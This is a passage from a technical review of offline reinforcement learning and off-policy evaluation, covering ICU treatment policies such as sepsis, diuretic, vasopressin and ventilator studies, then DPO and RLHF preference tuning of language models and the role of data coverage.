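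Other omissions can make a drug look more effective than it is. When doctors and a family decide to stop life-sustaining treatment, the vasopressors stop and the patient usually dies soon afterwards. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the records have no label to distinguish this from stopping the drug because the patient no longer needs it. Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by removing patients whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the record and who died within 24 hours. The rule relies on the consequences of the decision, so it can miss some cases. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) found that their programs consistently recommended vasopressors for patients near death,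 while doctors gave them about 40 per cent of the time. They warn that unrecorded family decisions to stop treatment could contribute to the difference.

### Fitted Q-evaluation and the dexmedetomidine study

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the need for records that match a policy from start to finish. It keeps the target policy π fixed and repeatedly trains a Q-network on the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

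Fitted Q-evaluation uses every recorded transition, and its target contains no maximum that would favour overestimates. But if doctors never gave the treatment π(s′) in states like s′, the network has to extrapolate its value. In the two-world example, fitted Q-evaluation of "go, then fast" would return an extrapolated value for "fast", discounted by one step.

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) used both approaches in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*. Every six hours, their program recommended a dose of dexmedetomidine, a sedative that may prevent delirium in intensive care. They tested it on 2,531 admissions from the hospital where they developed it and 274 from a hospital in another country.

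| Data | Method | Effective sample size | Learned policy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | Fitted Q-evaluation | Not applicable | 0.390 | −0.051 |
| First hospital | Weighted importance sampling | 3.33 of 2,531 | −0.475 | 0.283 |
| Second hospital | Fitted Q-evaluation | Not applicable | 0.186 | −0.436 |
| Second hospital | Weighted importance sampling | 8.00 of 274 | 0.923 | −0.251 |

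The two methods rank the policies differently at the first hospital. The effective sample size for importance sampling there is about three admissions, too few to show which policy was better, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the learned policy runs from −3.197 to 1.222. The interval from fitted Q-evaluation is much narrower, 0.361 to 0.420, but the estimate could still be wrong about doses that doctors rarely gave. At the second hospital the learned policy scored higher under both methods, which Lee and colleagues count as a strength despite the small effective sample size. They also conclude that the policy needs further off-policy evaluation.

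The records show directly how the doctors' policy performed, so it can be used to check evaluation methods. Lee and colleagues divided the first hospital's data into five test sets. Importance sampling gave the policy a value between 0.27 and 0.29 in each set, while fitted Q-evaluation gave values from −0.57 to 0.44. If both methods were measuring the same return, fitted Q-evaluation was unreliable even for the policy that produced the data.

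### Combining the two estimates

*Doubly robust estimation* starts with a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over patients of

Q(s, π(s)) + w · [r − Q(s, a)]

The first term is the model's prediction for the treatment the target policy would choose. The second is the model's error on the treatment the patient actually received, multiplied by the importance weight. With enough data and support, the estimate is correct if either the model or the weights are correct. For longer treatments, the method applies a similar correction at each step.

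Suppose a model predicts that 90 per cent of patients would survive with a drug. Doctors gave it to 20 of 100 patients, and 15 of those survived. Each treated patient has a weight of 5, so the average correction is 5 × (15 − 18)/100 = −0.15. The estimate falls from 90 to 75 per cent, the survival rate among the treated patients. If nobody had received the drug, every weight would be zero and the estimate would stay at 90 per cent.

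Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar effect in the sepsis data. Their model valued the learned policy at about 70, but they calculated that a policy under which no patient died would score only about 50 for a stay of average length. A weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy over the doctors' policy, but it carried over some of the model's overestimate. The possible advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without the model.

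Researchers often combine these methods. *DeepEN* (2025), a program for tube feeding in intensive care, trains fitted Q-evaluation models and uses them in a doubly robust estimate. It then converts the estimated values into clinical outcomes using the relationship between the two under the doctors' policy, which may not hold for a policy that feeds patients differently. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report that their sepsis policy scored 0.214 higher than the doctors' on a doubly robust estimate and also scored higher on fitted Q-evaluation.

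### Four checks before trusting an estimate

An evaluator can first check the **support in each state**, which is the number of patients there who received the recommended treatment. This would identify the AI Clinician's 237 weakly supported states. But the counts depend on how researchers define a state. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their clustering with 100 states and new random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. Using fewer actions raises the counts, which is partly why Nanayakkara and colleagues chose nine instead of 25, but each action then covers a wider range of doses. Even when every decision has good support, there may be no record of a patient who received the whole sequence of treatments.

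If the counts are adequate, the next check is the **calibration of the estimated behaviour policy**. The exact probability that a doctor would choose a treatment is unknown, so researchers estimate it from the same records. If the estimates are well calibrated, doctors gave the treatment in about 20 per cent of the cases where the estimate is 20 per cent. Small errors multiply across a patient's successive decisions. If the true probability is 70 per cent at each decision and the estimate is 60 per cent, a matching patient's weight is 4.7 times too large after ten decisions. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that is the same for everyone, but not one that affects only the sicker patients.

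Komorowski and colleagues tested how much this mattered by estimating the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings. The lower bound for the AI Clinician's policy was above the upper bound for the doctors' policy in 66.4 per cent of the clusterings. A well-calibrated model of the doctors' policy can also leave out a confounder. In the example with mild and severe patients, a model that ignores severity and gives everyone a 66 per cent chance of no drug is perfectly calibrated overall, but still gives the wrong answer, 7.5 per cent.

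The third check is **how concentrated the weights are**. Researchers can look at the effective sample size, the largest weights, and how the heavily weighted patients differ from the others. They can also check that the average weight is close to 1. In the ten-decision example, the effective sample size of 244 looks adequate, but the average weight is only 0.7 because the severe patients contribute nothing. The one-decision example with severity missing gives a wrong estimate even though it passes both tests, with an effective sample size of 660 and an average weight of 1.

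A policy can also score well overall but do badly for one group of patients. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a different sepsis program on 6,928 patients. The program scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors overall under weighted importance sampling, but 1.43 points lower where the viable treatments varied most, though the second difference could be due to chance.

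The last check is **sensitivity to unrecorded causes**. One measure, the *E-value*, is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. It can't show whether such a factor exists. Gottesman and colleagues say researchers have to judge that from clinical knowledge.

It can also miss bias from factors that are in the records. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for preventing blood clots in 44,894 stroke patients. The effective sample size was about 94, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation. With one reward, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors' by 0.0101, with an approximate E-value of 18.37, meaning that only a very strong unrecorded factor could have explained the advantage. Rhee then subtracted the part of each outcome that the patient's initial condition predicted,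 and the advantage fell to 0.0025, too small to distinguish from zero. In principle, subtracting the same prediction under both policies shouldn't change the difference between them, so the drop suggests that the original estimate reflected how ill patients were to begin with. Rhee treats the subtraction as a stress test, not a corrected estimate of the treatment's benefit.

### Testing in British hospitals

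Researchers have since studied how doctors respond to the AI Clinician. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) based its study of clinicians on the model, and *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the model's dose suggestions in 24 patient scenarios. Such studies can measure whether advice changes a prescription, but not whether the change helps a patient.

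Imperial College London, where the project is based, also planned two hospital studies. The first, *AI Clinician XP1*, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. It was to run the program in "shadow mode" in two NHS trusts, without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty. *AI Clinician XP2*, the second study, describes that stage as done, with off-duty doctors reviewing batches of patient data. However, Imperial's registry entry for the first study, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, still lists it as enrolling.

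XP2 would run the program in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with an estimated 64 participants. It was meant to test whether this was practical before a large randomised trial measured any effect on patients. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but the *AI Clinician XP2* registry record dates from that February and lists the study's status as unknown.

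## Treatment policies that stay close to clinical practice

Importance sampling could provide little information about policies like the AI Clinician's because so few patients received the recommended treatment throughout their stay. A policy that changes only a few of the doctors' decisions matches more records. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) built such a policy for loop diuretics, drugs that make the body excrete more salt and water, in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. (The dexmedetomidine study had a different lead author named Lee.) Doctors give loop diuretics to patients who are short of breath because fluid has built up in their lungs, but they differ over when to start and stop the drugs.

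The records covered 36,570 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, an academic hospital. All the patients were adults who came through the emergency department and needed extra oxygen within a day. The policy chooses once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give a loop diuretic. The researchers trained it on 29,765 hospitalisations from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019. The reward was 100 for leaving hospital alive and −100 for dying there.

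### From hospital records to 60 states

The researchers divided each stay into days starting at 6 a.m., just before doctors make most treatment decisions. They described each day with 243 numbers, including vital signs, laboratory results and past treatments. A neural network compressed these numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the days into states.

Clusters can change a great deal depending on which patients are used to form them. The researchers therefore randomly split the 2015–2018 data into training and validation sets ten times, and built candidate state definitions with 20 to 160 states from each split. They chose among these definitions the same way they chose the learning algorithm's settings.

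The chosen definition had 60 states, with an average of 3,769 daily records in each. With two actions per state, there were about 1,900 records per state-action pair on average. The AI Clinician, with 750 states and 25 actions, had about ten per pair.

To estimate the behaviour policy, the researchers counted how often doctors gave the drug in each state. They then compared the estimated death rate under this policy with the actual rate in 2019, and both were 6.2 per cent. However, the doctors' policy had an effective sample size of 6,805, the full test set, which implies equal weights. Equal weights reproduce the actual death rate however badly the states describe the patients, so the match doesn't show that the states describe them well.

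To handle rare actions during learning, the researchers used a rule from BCQ that excluded actions doctors were unlikely to take in a state, and a penalty from MOReL that discouraged state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes. They scored each combination of settings by weighted importance sampling across the ten splits and rejected policies whose effective sample size was too small. They then used the best settings to retrain the policy on all the 2015–2018 data.

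### Leaving a decision to the doctors

As a last change before testing, the researchers had the policy *defer* to the doctors in states where the estimated outcome was nearly the same with or without the drug. Deferring also reduces the number of alerts, which matters because doctors start to ignore alerts that are often unhelpful.

The policy defers based on the estimated effect of treatment, not on how often doctors gave it. Suppose it defers when the two values differ by less than 1, and the BCQ rule excludes any action that doctors took less than 5 per cent of the time.

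| Doctors give the drug | Value with drug | Value without | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 90.2 | 90.0 | The policy defers |
| 40% of the time | 94 | 90 | The policy recommends the drug |
| 1% of the time | 94 | 90 | The BCQ rule excludes the drug |

A drug may make a difference even when its estimated effect is small. Suppose it lowers the death rate by three percentage points, but doctors give it to patients whose risk was three points higher for reasons nobody recorded. Treated and untreated patients then die at the same rate, and the policy defers. Those patients still receive their usual care, so the mistake deprives them of an improvement but does no new harm.

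Deferral also makes the policy much easier to evaluate. In a deferral state, the policy gives each action the same probability as the doctors do, so that day leaves the patient's importance weight unchanged. If doctors agree with a deterministic policy on 80 per cent of days, only 17 per cent of eight-day stays match it throughout. If the policy defers on five of the eight days, 51 per cent of stays match it on the other three.

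### Two states account for most of the estimated benefit

The policy deferred in 36 of the 60 states. In 22 others it always recommended whatever most doctors did, and in the last two it recommended the drug although most doctors withheld it. The 2019 records show how many decisions would have changed:

| States | What the policy does | Daily records | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Defers | 31,832 | None |
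| 22 | Recommends the majority action | 18,819 | 1,940 (10%) |
| 2 | Recommends the drug against the majority | 2,940 | 1,918 (65%) |

Overall, the policy disagreed with doctors slightly less often than doctors disagreed with one another, 21.2 per cent of the time against 22.9 per cent. This can happen when a policy follows the majority. If 90 per cent of doctors choose one action and the rest all choose another, a policy that always chooses the first disagrees with 10 per cent of their decisions, while two doctors picked at random disagree 18 per cent of the time.

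Patients in the two divergent states averaged about 69 years old, compared with 63 for all patients. Their blood tests suggested excess fluid and mildly impaired kidneys. The kidney results may explain why doctors gave the drug only about a third of the time.

| | All 2019 hospitalisations | Those that included a divergent state |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 6,805 | 2,152 |
| Death rate under the doctors | 6.22% | 3.80% |
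| Estimated death rate under the policy | 5.70% | 2.22% |
| Estimated reduction, in percentage points | 0.52 | 1.58 |
| 95% interval for the reduction | −0.03 to 1.05 | 0.38 to 2.75 |
| Effective sample size | 3,168 | 550 |

The study's main result, a 1.6-point fall in mortality, applies only to the 2,152 hospitalisations in which patients passed through the two divergent states. It amounts to about 34 fewer deaths. The 0.52-point fall across all 6,805 hospitalisations amounts to about 35 fewer deaths, so nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from the smaller group.

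For those patients, the evidence is fairly thin. An ordinary sample of 550 people with a death rate of 2.2 per cent would contain about 12 deaths. The interval accounts for the uncertainty from having so few deaths, but not for confounding. Within a state, doctors may have withheld the drug from the patients with the weakest kidneys, in which case the treated patients would have been more likely to survive even without it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some confounding may remain. Fitted Q-evaluation and two other methods also favoured the policy, but they used the same records.

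### Removing parts of the procedure

The researchers repeated the work after removing deferral, multiple data splits and the search over state definitions in every combination. Without deferral, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10 per cent of the validation set. The BCQ rule and MOReL's penalty were therefore not enough to keep the policy close to practice. The tests never removed those two constraints, so they don't show how much either one contributed.

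With deferral in place, the worst results were:

| Data splits | State definitions | Estimated death rate | Resampled test sets in which the policy beat the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 7.46% | 20.2% |
| One | Several | 6.24% | 44.9% |
| Several | One | 6.00% | 70.7% |
| Several | Several | 5.70% | 96.7% |

An unlucky split could thus produce a policy with a higher estimated death rate than the doctors' 6.22 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the full procedure because its "worst" result is the study's main result, while those in the other rows are the lowest scores among alternative splits or state definitions.

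### Recommendations only where doctors differ

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) chose where to make recommendations based on variation in treatment rather than estimated treatment effects. They studied 15,653 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure, using the same Boston database that was used to develop the AI Clinician. Each hour, a patient could receive fluids, vasopressors, both or neither.

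The researchers trained a similarity measure that compares patients on the features that best predict treatment. A treatment counted as an option for a patient if at least 20 very similar patients had received it. They marked a decision point wherever there were two or more options and grouped these points into 19 "decision regions". The policy follows usual practice outside these regions.

They split a region further if patients who received different treatments also differed too much in their recorded condition, or if more than 20 per cent of patients who left it came back within three time steps. Such loops can mislead a learner into treating a return to the region as a way to put off death indefinitely.

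The study tested three rewards, based on blood pressure, the risk of death and final survival. All three policies scored better than the doctors under weighted importance sampling, with effective sample sizes of 771, 785 and 705 out of 1,000.

These sizes partly result from capping the largest 5 per cent of the weights. In the earlier example of ten records, one with a weight of 91 and nine with weights of 1, the effective sample size was 1.2. Capping the large weight at 10 raises it to 3.3, but the cap adds no information and can bias the estimate.

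With only 19 regions, doctors could inspect every recommendation, and some looked doubtful. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment, while doctors were split. Zhang and colleagues suggest that every option may lead to a poor outcome there. The rule in the diuretic study would have made the policy defer if the estimated difference was small enough.

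Doctors who treat similar patients differently may also have reasons that the data do not include. The researchers read the notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation. They found general plans, such as reducing a vasopressor when the patient could tolerate it, but no reasons for particular decisions.

### Treatments that nobody tried

Neither approach can find a useful treatment that doctors never gave. The hypotension method would exclude a treatment that only 19 similar patients had received, even if all 19 survived. A larger dataset could bring that number above 20, but it would not help with a treatment that no doctor uses. The diuretic policy only chooses whether to give a loop diuretic, so it cannot suggest a different drug or dose.

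Staying with familiar treatments, like choosing "slow" in the two-world example, avoids a possible harm but gives up a possible benefit. Only evidence from outside the record, such as a trial, can show whether an untried treatment is better.

### A vasopressin rule far from usual practice

A policy with a simple choice of actions can still differ from clinical practice. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. They used records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to develop a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin, then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

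Doctors in the test hospitals gave vasopressin to 31 per cent of patients, but the rule recommended it for 87 per cent. More than half of the patients therefore never received a drug that the rule recommended. Among 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338 started it in the hour that the rule recommended.

Such large differences leave few patients whose treatment followed the rule exactly. The main article reports neither an effective sample size nor a limit on rare actions, so it doesn't show how many patients determined the rule's estimated value.

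OVISS reports two results that are easy to confuse. The first is an estimate, from weighted importance sampling, that the rule scores 31 points higher than the doctors, with a 95 per cent interval of 15 to 52. These points combine survival with blood pressure, lactate (a blood marker of shock), organ failure and norepinephrine dose, so they can't be read as lives saved.

The second is an association between agreement and outcome. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death were 19 per cent lower when a patient's treatment matched the rule. This figure comes from comparing patients whom doctors had already treated, but *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a critique of OVISS, presents it as the projected effect of letting the rule guide treatment.

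Patients whose treatment matches a rule can have better survival than other patients even if following the rule has no effect. Suppose 800 patients are mildly ill and 5 per cent of them die, while 200 are severely ill and 40 per cent die, whatever their treatment. If doctors' choices match the rule for 90 per cent of the mild cases and half of the severe ones, the death rate is about 9 per cent among patients whose treatment matched the rule and 24 per cent among the others.

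If the records include severity, importance sampling correctly estimates a death rate of 12 per cent under both the rule and the doctors. A randomised trial would not need severity to be recorded.

OVISS adjusted for many recorded factors, but not for the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it. Its E-value was 1.46, so an unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of agreement and the risk of death by 46 per cent could explain the association. The association was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, used two-hour periods, or weighted the parts of the reward equally.

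Murray and colleagues also question the reward, which subtracts 20 for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine dose. Ignoring discounting, 21 hourly reductions would outweigh a death. They also point out that the relative risk of death in randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04), which leaves the benefit uncertain. Those trials did not test the OVISS rule, and better timing might produce a larger effect.

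The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (VASSPR) trial describes a randomised comparison of when to start vasopressin. Hospitals switch between starting it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and waiting until that dose reaches 0.4. The trial can show whether starting earlier helps, but it doesn't test the OVISS rule, which also relies on organ failure, lactate and time since the onset of shock.

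### Ventilator settings

Staying within the data is harder with ventilators because doctors adjust several settings at once. Six settings with five levels each would give 15,625 combinations, most of them rare. Some settings are also continuous, while others are discrete. Current methods handle this mixture poorly, according to *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025).

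VentPilot, a program published in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings learned from patient records and the preferences of intensive-care doctors. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, discusses it in *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). The developers built the program using the records of 3,002 adults, then tested it first on records of 283 from Seoul National University Hospital and then on 1,011 from the Mayo Clinic.

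Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Like the odds ratio in OVISS, these figures are associations between outcomes and how closely care matched the recommendations. The comparison adjusted for recorded differences, but a patient who is recovering well may be easier to keep on the recommended settings and may also come off the ventilator sooner.

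The developers also estimated VentPilot's value with fitted Q-evaluation, and it was again higher than the doctors'. That estimate is in units of the program's reward, so it doesn't confirm the 5.0 or 3.1 days. It also relies on extrapolation wherever VentPilot recommends a combination of settings that doctors rarely used.

No patient in the study received care guided by VentPilot, and its developers call for clinical evaluation of its safety and effects. In a randomised trial, doctors could see the recommendations for some patients but not others, and researchers could then compare ventilator-free days between the two groups.

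## Language models tuned on fixed preference data

A language model answers a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often tune such models on preference data, which contain two responses to each prompt and a label showing which one somebody preferred. The prompt is the state, and most of the theory treats the whole response as a single action.

With patients or robots, the learner had to estimate what would happen after an action, but with text it can compute the next state exactly, because that state is the text so far plus the new token. The data lack human judgments of nearly all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a preference dataset typically contains two per prompt.

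### From ranked pairs to a reward

The usual way to learn from preferences is to assume that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response. Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent. The model rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

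*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses this assumption in two stages. Developers first train a separate network, the *reward model*, to predict the recorded preferences. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average of

reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the model being tuned, and π_ref is the *reference model*, usually a copy from before preference tuning. The second term penalises distance from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

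Researchers call RLHF "online" because the language model keeps generating new responses during training. A reward model, rather than a person, scores those responses. The reward model was trained on the same fixed preferences, so it also has to extrapolate.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the reward model and the sampling. They started from the known solution to the RLHF problem, in which the best policy is proportional to

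π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Solving this for the reward gives β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)] )

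Each ratio is the tuned model's probability of writing the response divided by the reference model's. Multiplying the logarithm of the ratio by β gives the response's *implicit reward*. The function σ converts the difference between the two implicit rewards into a predicted probability that people prefer y₊, and the loss is small when that probability is high.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the prediction is 50 per cent. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of y₊ and halving that of y₋ raises the prediction to only 53 per cent. For the prediction to reach 73 per cent, training has to multiply the ratio of y₊'s probability to y₋'s by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A small β therefore allows the model to move very far from the reference.

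### A response that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model writes each a third of the time. People have compared A with B many times and preferred A 80 per cent of the time, but nobody has compared C with anything. With β = 1, the average loss is lowest when the model is four times as likely to write A as B, whatever the probability of C.

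| Reward of C, if B's is 0 and A's is 1.4 | Best policy: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.3 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 2.3 | 27% | 7% | 67% |
| 4.6 | 4% | 1% | 95% |

All three policies have the same DPO loss. As in the two-world example, more comparisons of A with B would not show which policy is right. A reward model trained on these comparisons would also have to extrapolate C's reward.

If the model had a separate adjustable score for each response, the loss would not depend on C's score, and C's probability would shift only because the three probabilities must add up to 1. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) similarly states an idealised theorem that DPO training gives no signal to raise the probability of a good response if the source of the recorded pairs never produces it.

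A real language model uses the same parameters for every response. Suppose a single number θ controls all three probabilities, and those of A and B are proportional to e^θ and 1. If C is worded like A, its probability might also be proportional to e^θ. Fitting the comparisons then raises C's probability from 33 to 44 per cent. If C's probability is instead proportional to e^(−θ), fitting the same comparisons lowers it to 5 per cent. The change depends on how the model represents C, and it helps only if responses with similar representations also have similar merit.

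### What sampling from the current model adds in theory

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and RLHF need different coverage, although early papers had treated them as equivalent because they start from the same objective. They measure coverage by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), a one-step version of the concentrability coefficient with the reference model as the source of the data.

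*Global coverage*, also called all-policy coverage, requires a limit on the ratio of the probability any policy gives a response to the probability the reference model gives it. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, that limit must be at least 10⁴⁷⁰. *Local coverage* requires a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

The analysis assumes that rewards are bounded, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the recorded responses come from the reference model. Under these assumptions, DPO can't guarantee any level of performance without global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. The argument for RLHF has two parts:

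1. The reward model must be accurate on average for responses the reference model writes. If the tuned model writes no response more than C times as often as the reference model does, its average squared reward error is at most C times as large.
2. The KL penalty keeps the tuned model in the region where C is limited. Computing this penalty requires samples from the current model, because it averages the log ratio over the responses that model writes.

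The DPO loss uses only recorded responses, so it can't measure the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model never writes a response C, any policy that writes C has an infinite divergence from it, so RLHF keeps C's probability at zero even if the reward model badly overrates C. The DPO loss can be the same whether C has a probability of zero or 95 per cent.

Local coverage can still be poor. With a KL limit of 1, a policy can generate a response 10 per cent of the time even if the reference model generates it 22,000 times less often. Song and colleagues must therefore assume that C is reasonably small within the limit. Their guarantee also doesn't help the learner find an excellent response that the reference model almost never generates.

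*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that the proof of the negative result constructs a bad policy whose implicit rewards are close to the true ones, but that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever produce that policy in practice.

Song and colleagues also propose a hybrid, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty computed from fresh samples, which need no preference labels. In the three-response example, if the model keeps A four times as likely as B, the KL divergence from the reference is smallest when A, B and C have probabilities of 50, 12 and 38 per cent. The penalty keeps C near its original probability but provides no information about C's quality. In experiments, HyPO outperformed DPO on summarisation and general chat, and on summarisation it also stayed closer to the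 reference model.

### The online learner's data in shuffled order

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) noted that experiments had given conflicting results on whether offline methods were good enough. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested several possible causes of the gap, including coverage.

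The experiments used four public preference datasets on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A "golden" model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every pair in place of human judges. The offline learner, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on these pairs. The online learner was the same size and used the same loss, IPO, which is closely related to DPO's. It generated two new responses to each prompt, and a preference model trained on the relabelled pairs chose between them. The researchers scored each learner by how often the golden model preferred its responses to those of a fixed baseline.

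At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online learner generally did better, and its best score was higher on all four datasets. This advantage is harder to explain than the one in Hopper or Atari, where an online learner observes real rewards when it acts. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that sampling from the current model creates no new information about preferences, and that passing the data through a reward model can lose information but not add any.

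One possible explanation is that the online learner trains on a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair the online learner had produced, with its label, and gave them to an offline learner. The design follows the Atari tandem experiment, except that both learners started from the same weights. An offline learner given the pairs in their original order would therefore make the same updates and become the same model, so the researchers shuffled the pairs.

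The shuffled data improved the offline learner only slightly, and a large gap remained between the two learners. Both had the same prompts, responses and labels, so their coverage was identical. If coverage were the only cause of the gap, the gap should have disappeared, so the order of the data must also matter.

The order of comparisons can matter because a comparison is most useful while the model is likely to write the responses in it. Halving the probability of a response that the model writes 20 per cent of the time frees 10 percentage points for better responses, while halving a probability of 0.001 per cent frees almost nothing. The online learner always trains on responses it currently tends to write. In shuffled data, many early comparisons involve responses that only a later version would write. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses can be slightly out of date.

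Two other results fit this explanation. Offline training on pairs of good responses, all written by the finished online model, barely improved on the starting model. Training worked better when each pair included at least one response from the starting model. The offline learners learned to pick the preferred response from a recorded pair with 60 to 70 per cent accuracy. The online learners stayed at about 50 per cent or below but wrote better responses, so a low loss on recorded pairs is weak evidence that a model writes well.

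The experiment doesn't rule out coverage as a partial cause. On the general-chat dataset, the shuffled data brought the offline learner close to the online one. With a different loss, which trains the model only to imitate the preferred response, the shuffled data closed the gap on more datasets. The gap between the online learner and the offline learner with shuffled data also shrank on two of three tasks as the models grew to 11 billion parameters. Developers now tune much larger models, for which order may matter less than it did in the main experiment.

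### Tuning between offline and online

A developer doesn't have to generate new responses at every training step if slightly outdated ones are good enough. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that writes the training responses receives the latest weights. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. An automatic checker marked its answers to mathematics problems, and an existing reward model scored its chat responses.

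| Method | Writer updated | Mathematics (Math500), % correct | Chat (AlpacaEval), % of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | — | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | — |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | — | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, an online method without pairs | Every step | 58.1 | 75.2 |

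In mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step, given standard errors of more than one point. In chat, updating every 100 steps made training unstable, but updating every 10 steps came close to fully online training.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of order, because the online learner also receives scores for responses that the offline learner never has. In mathematics, the checker scores each new answer correctly, as if the learner in the three-response example could write C and find out whether it was right. In chat, the new scores are only as good as the reward model, which favoured long responses. The researchers corrected for length when they chose which version of each model to test.

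Pan and colleagues tuned another 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mostly offline pairs, mixed with some in which the model being tuned had written the rejected response. When the preferred responses were good, replacing 10 per cent of the data with these pairs raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, and replacing 20 per cent raised it to 39.2. When the preferred responses were poor, the same replacements raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7 and 27.4, respectively.

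The quality of the preferred responses mattered more than the mixture. Improving the preferred response from "low" to "best" raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected response was always the worst available. Changing the rejected response moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5 when the best response was always preferred. Adding the model's own failures therefore helps most when the data already contain good responses.

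### How coverage improves during training

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for updating the model that generates the responses being compared. Training on a first batch of comparisons moves the model closer to the target policy. Its next responses then resemble the target's more closely, so comparisons between them are more informative and the next update is more accurate.

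The proof applies to an idealised model whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from a normalising term. It also assumes that the target policy is in the model class, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that an exact source of human preferences labels every new pair. This last assumption is stronger than assuming a reward model trained on old data, because the learner keeps receiving new judgements.

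Let C be the coverage coefficient at the start, R the size of the region that contains the target parameters, and ε the permitted error. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of comparisons required are

- at least C/ε² for any offline method
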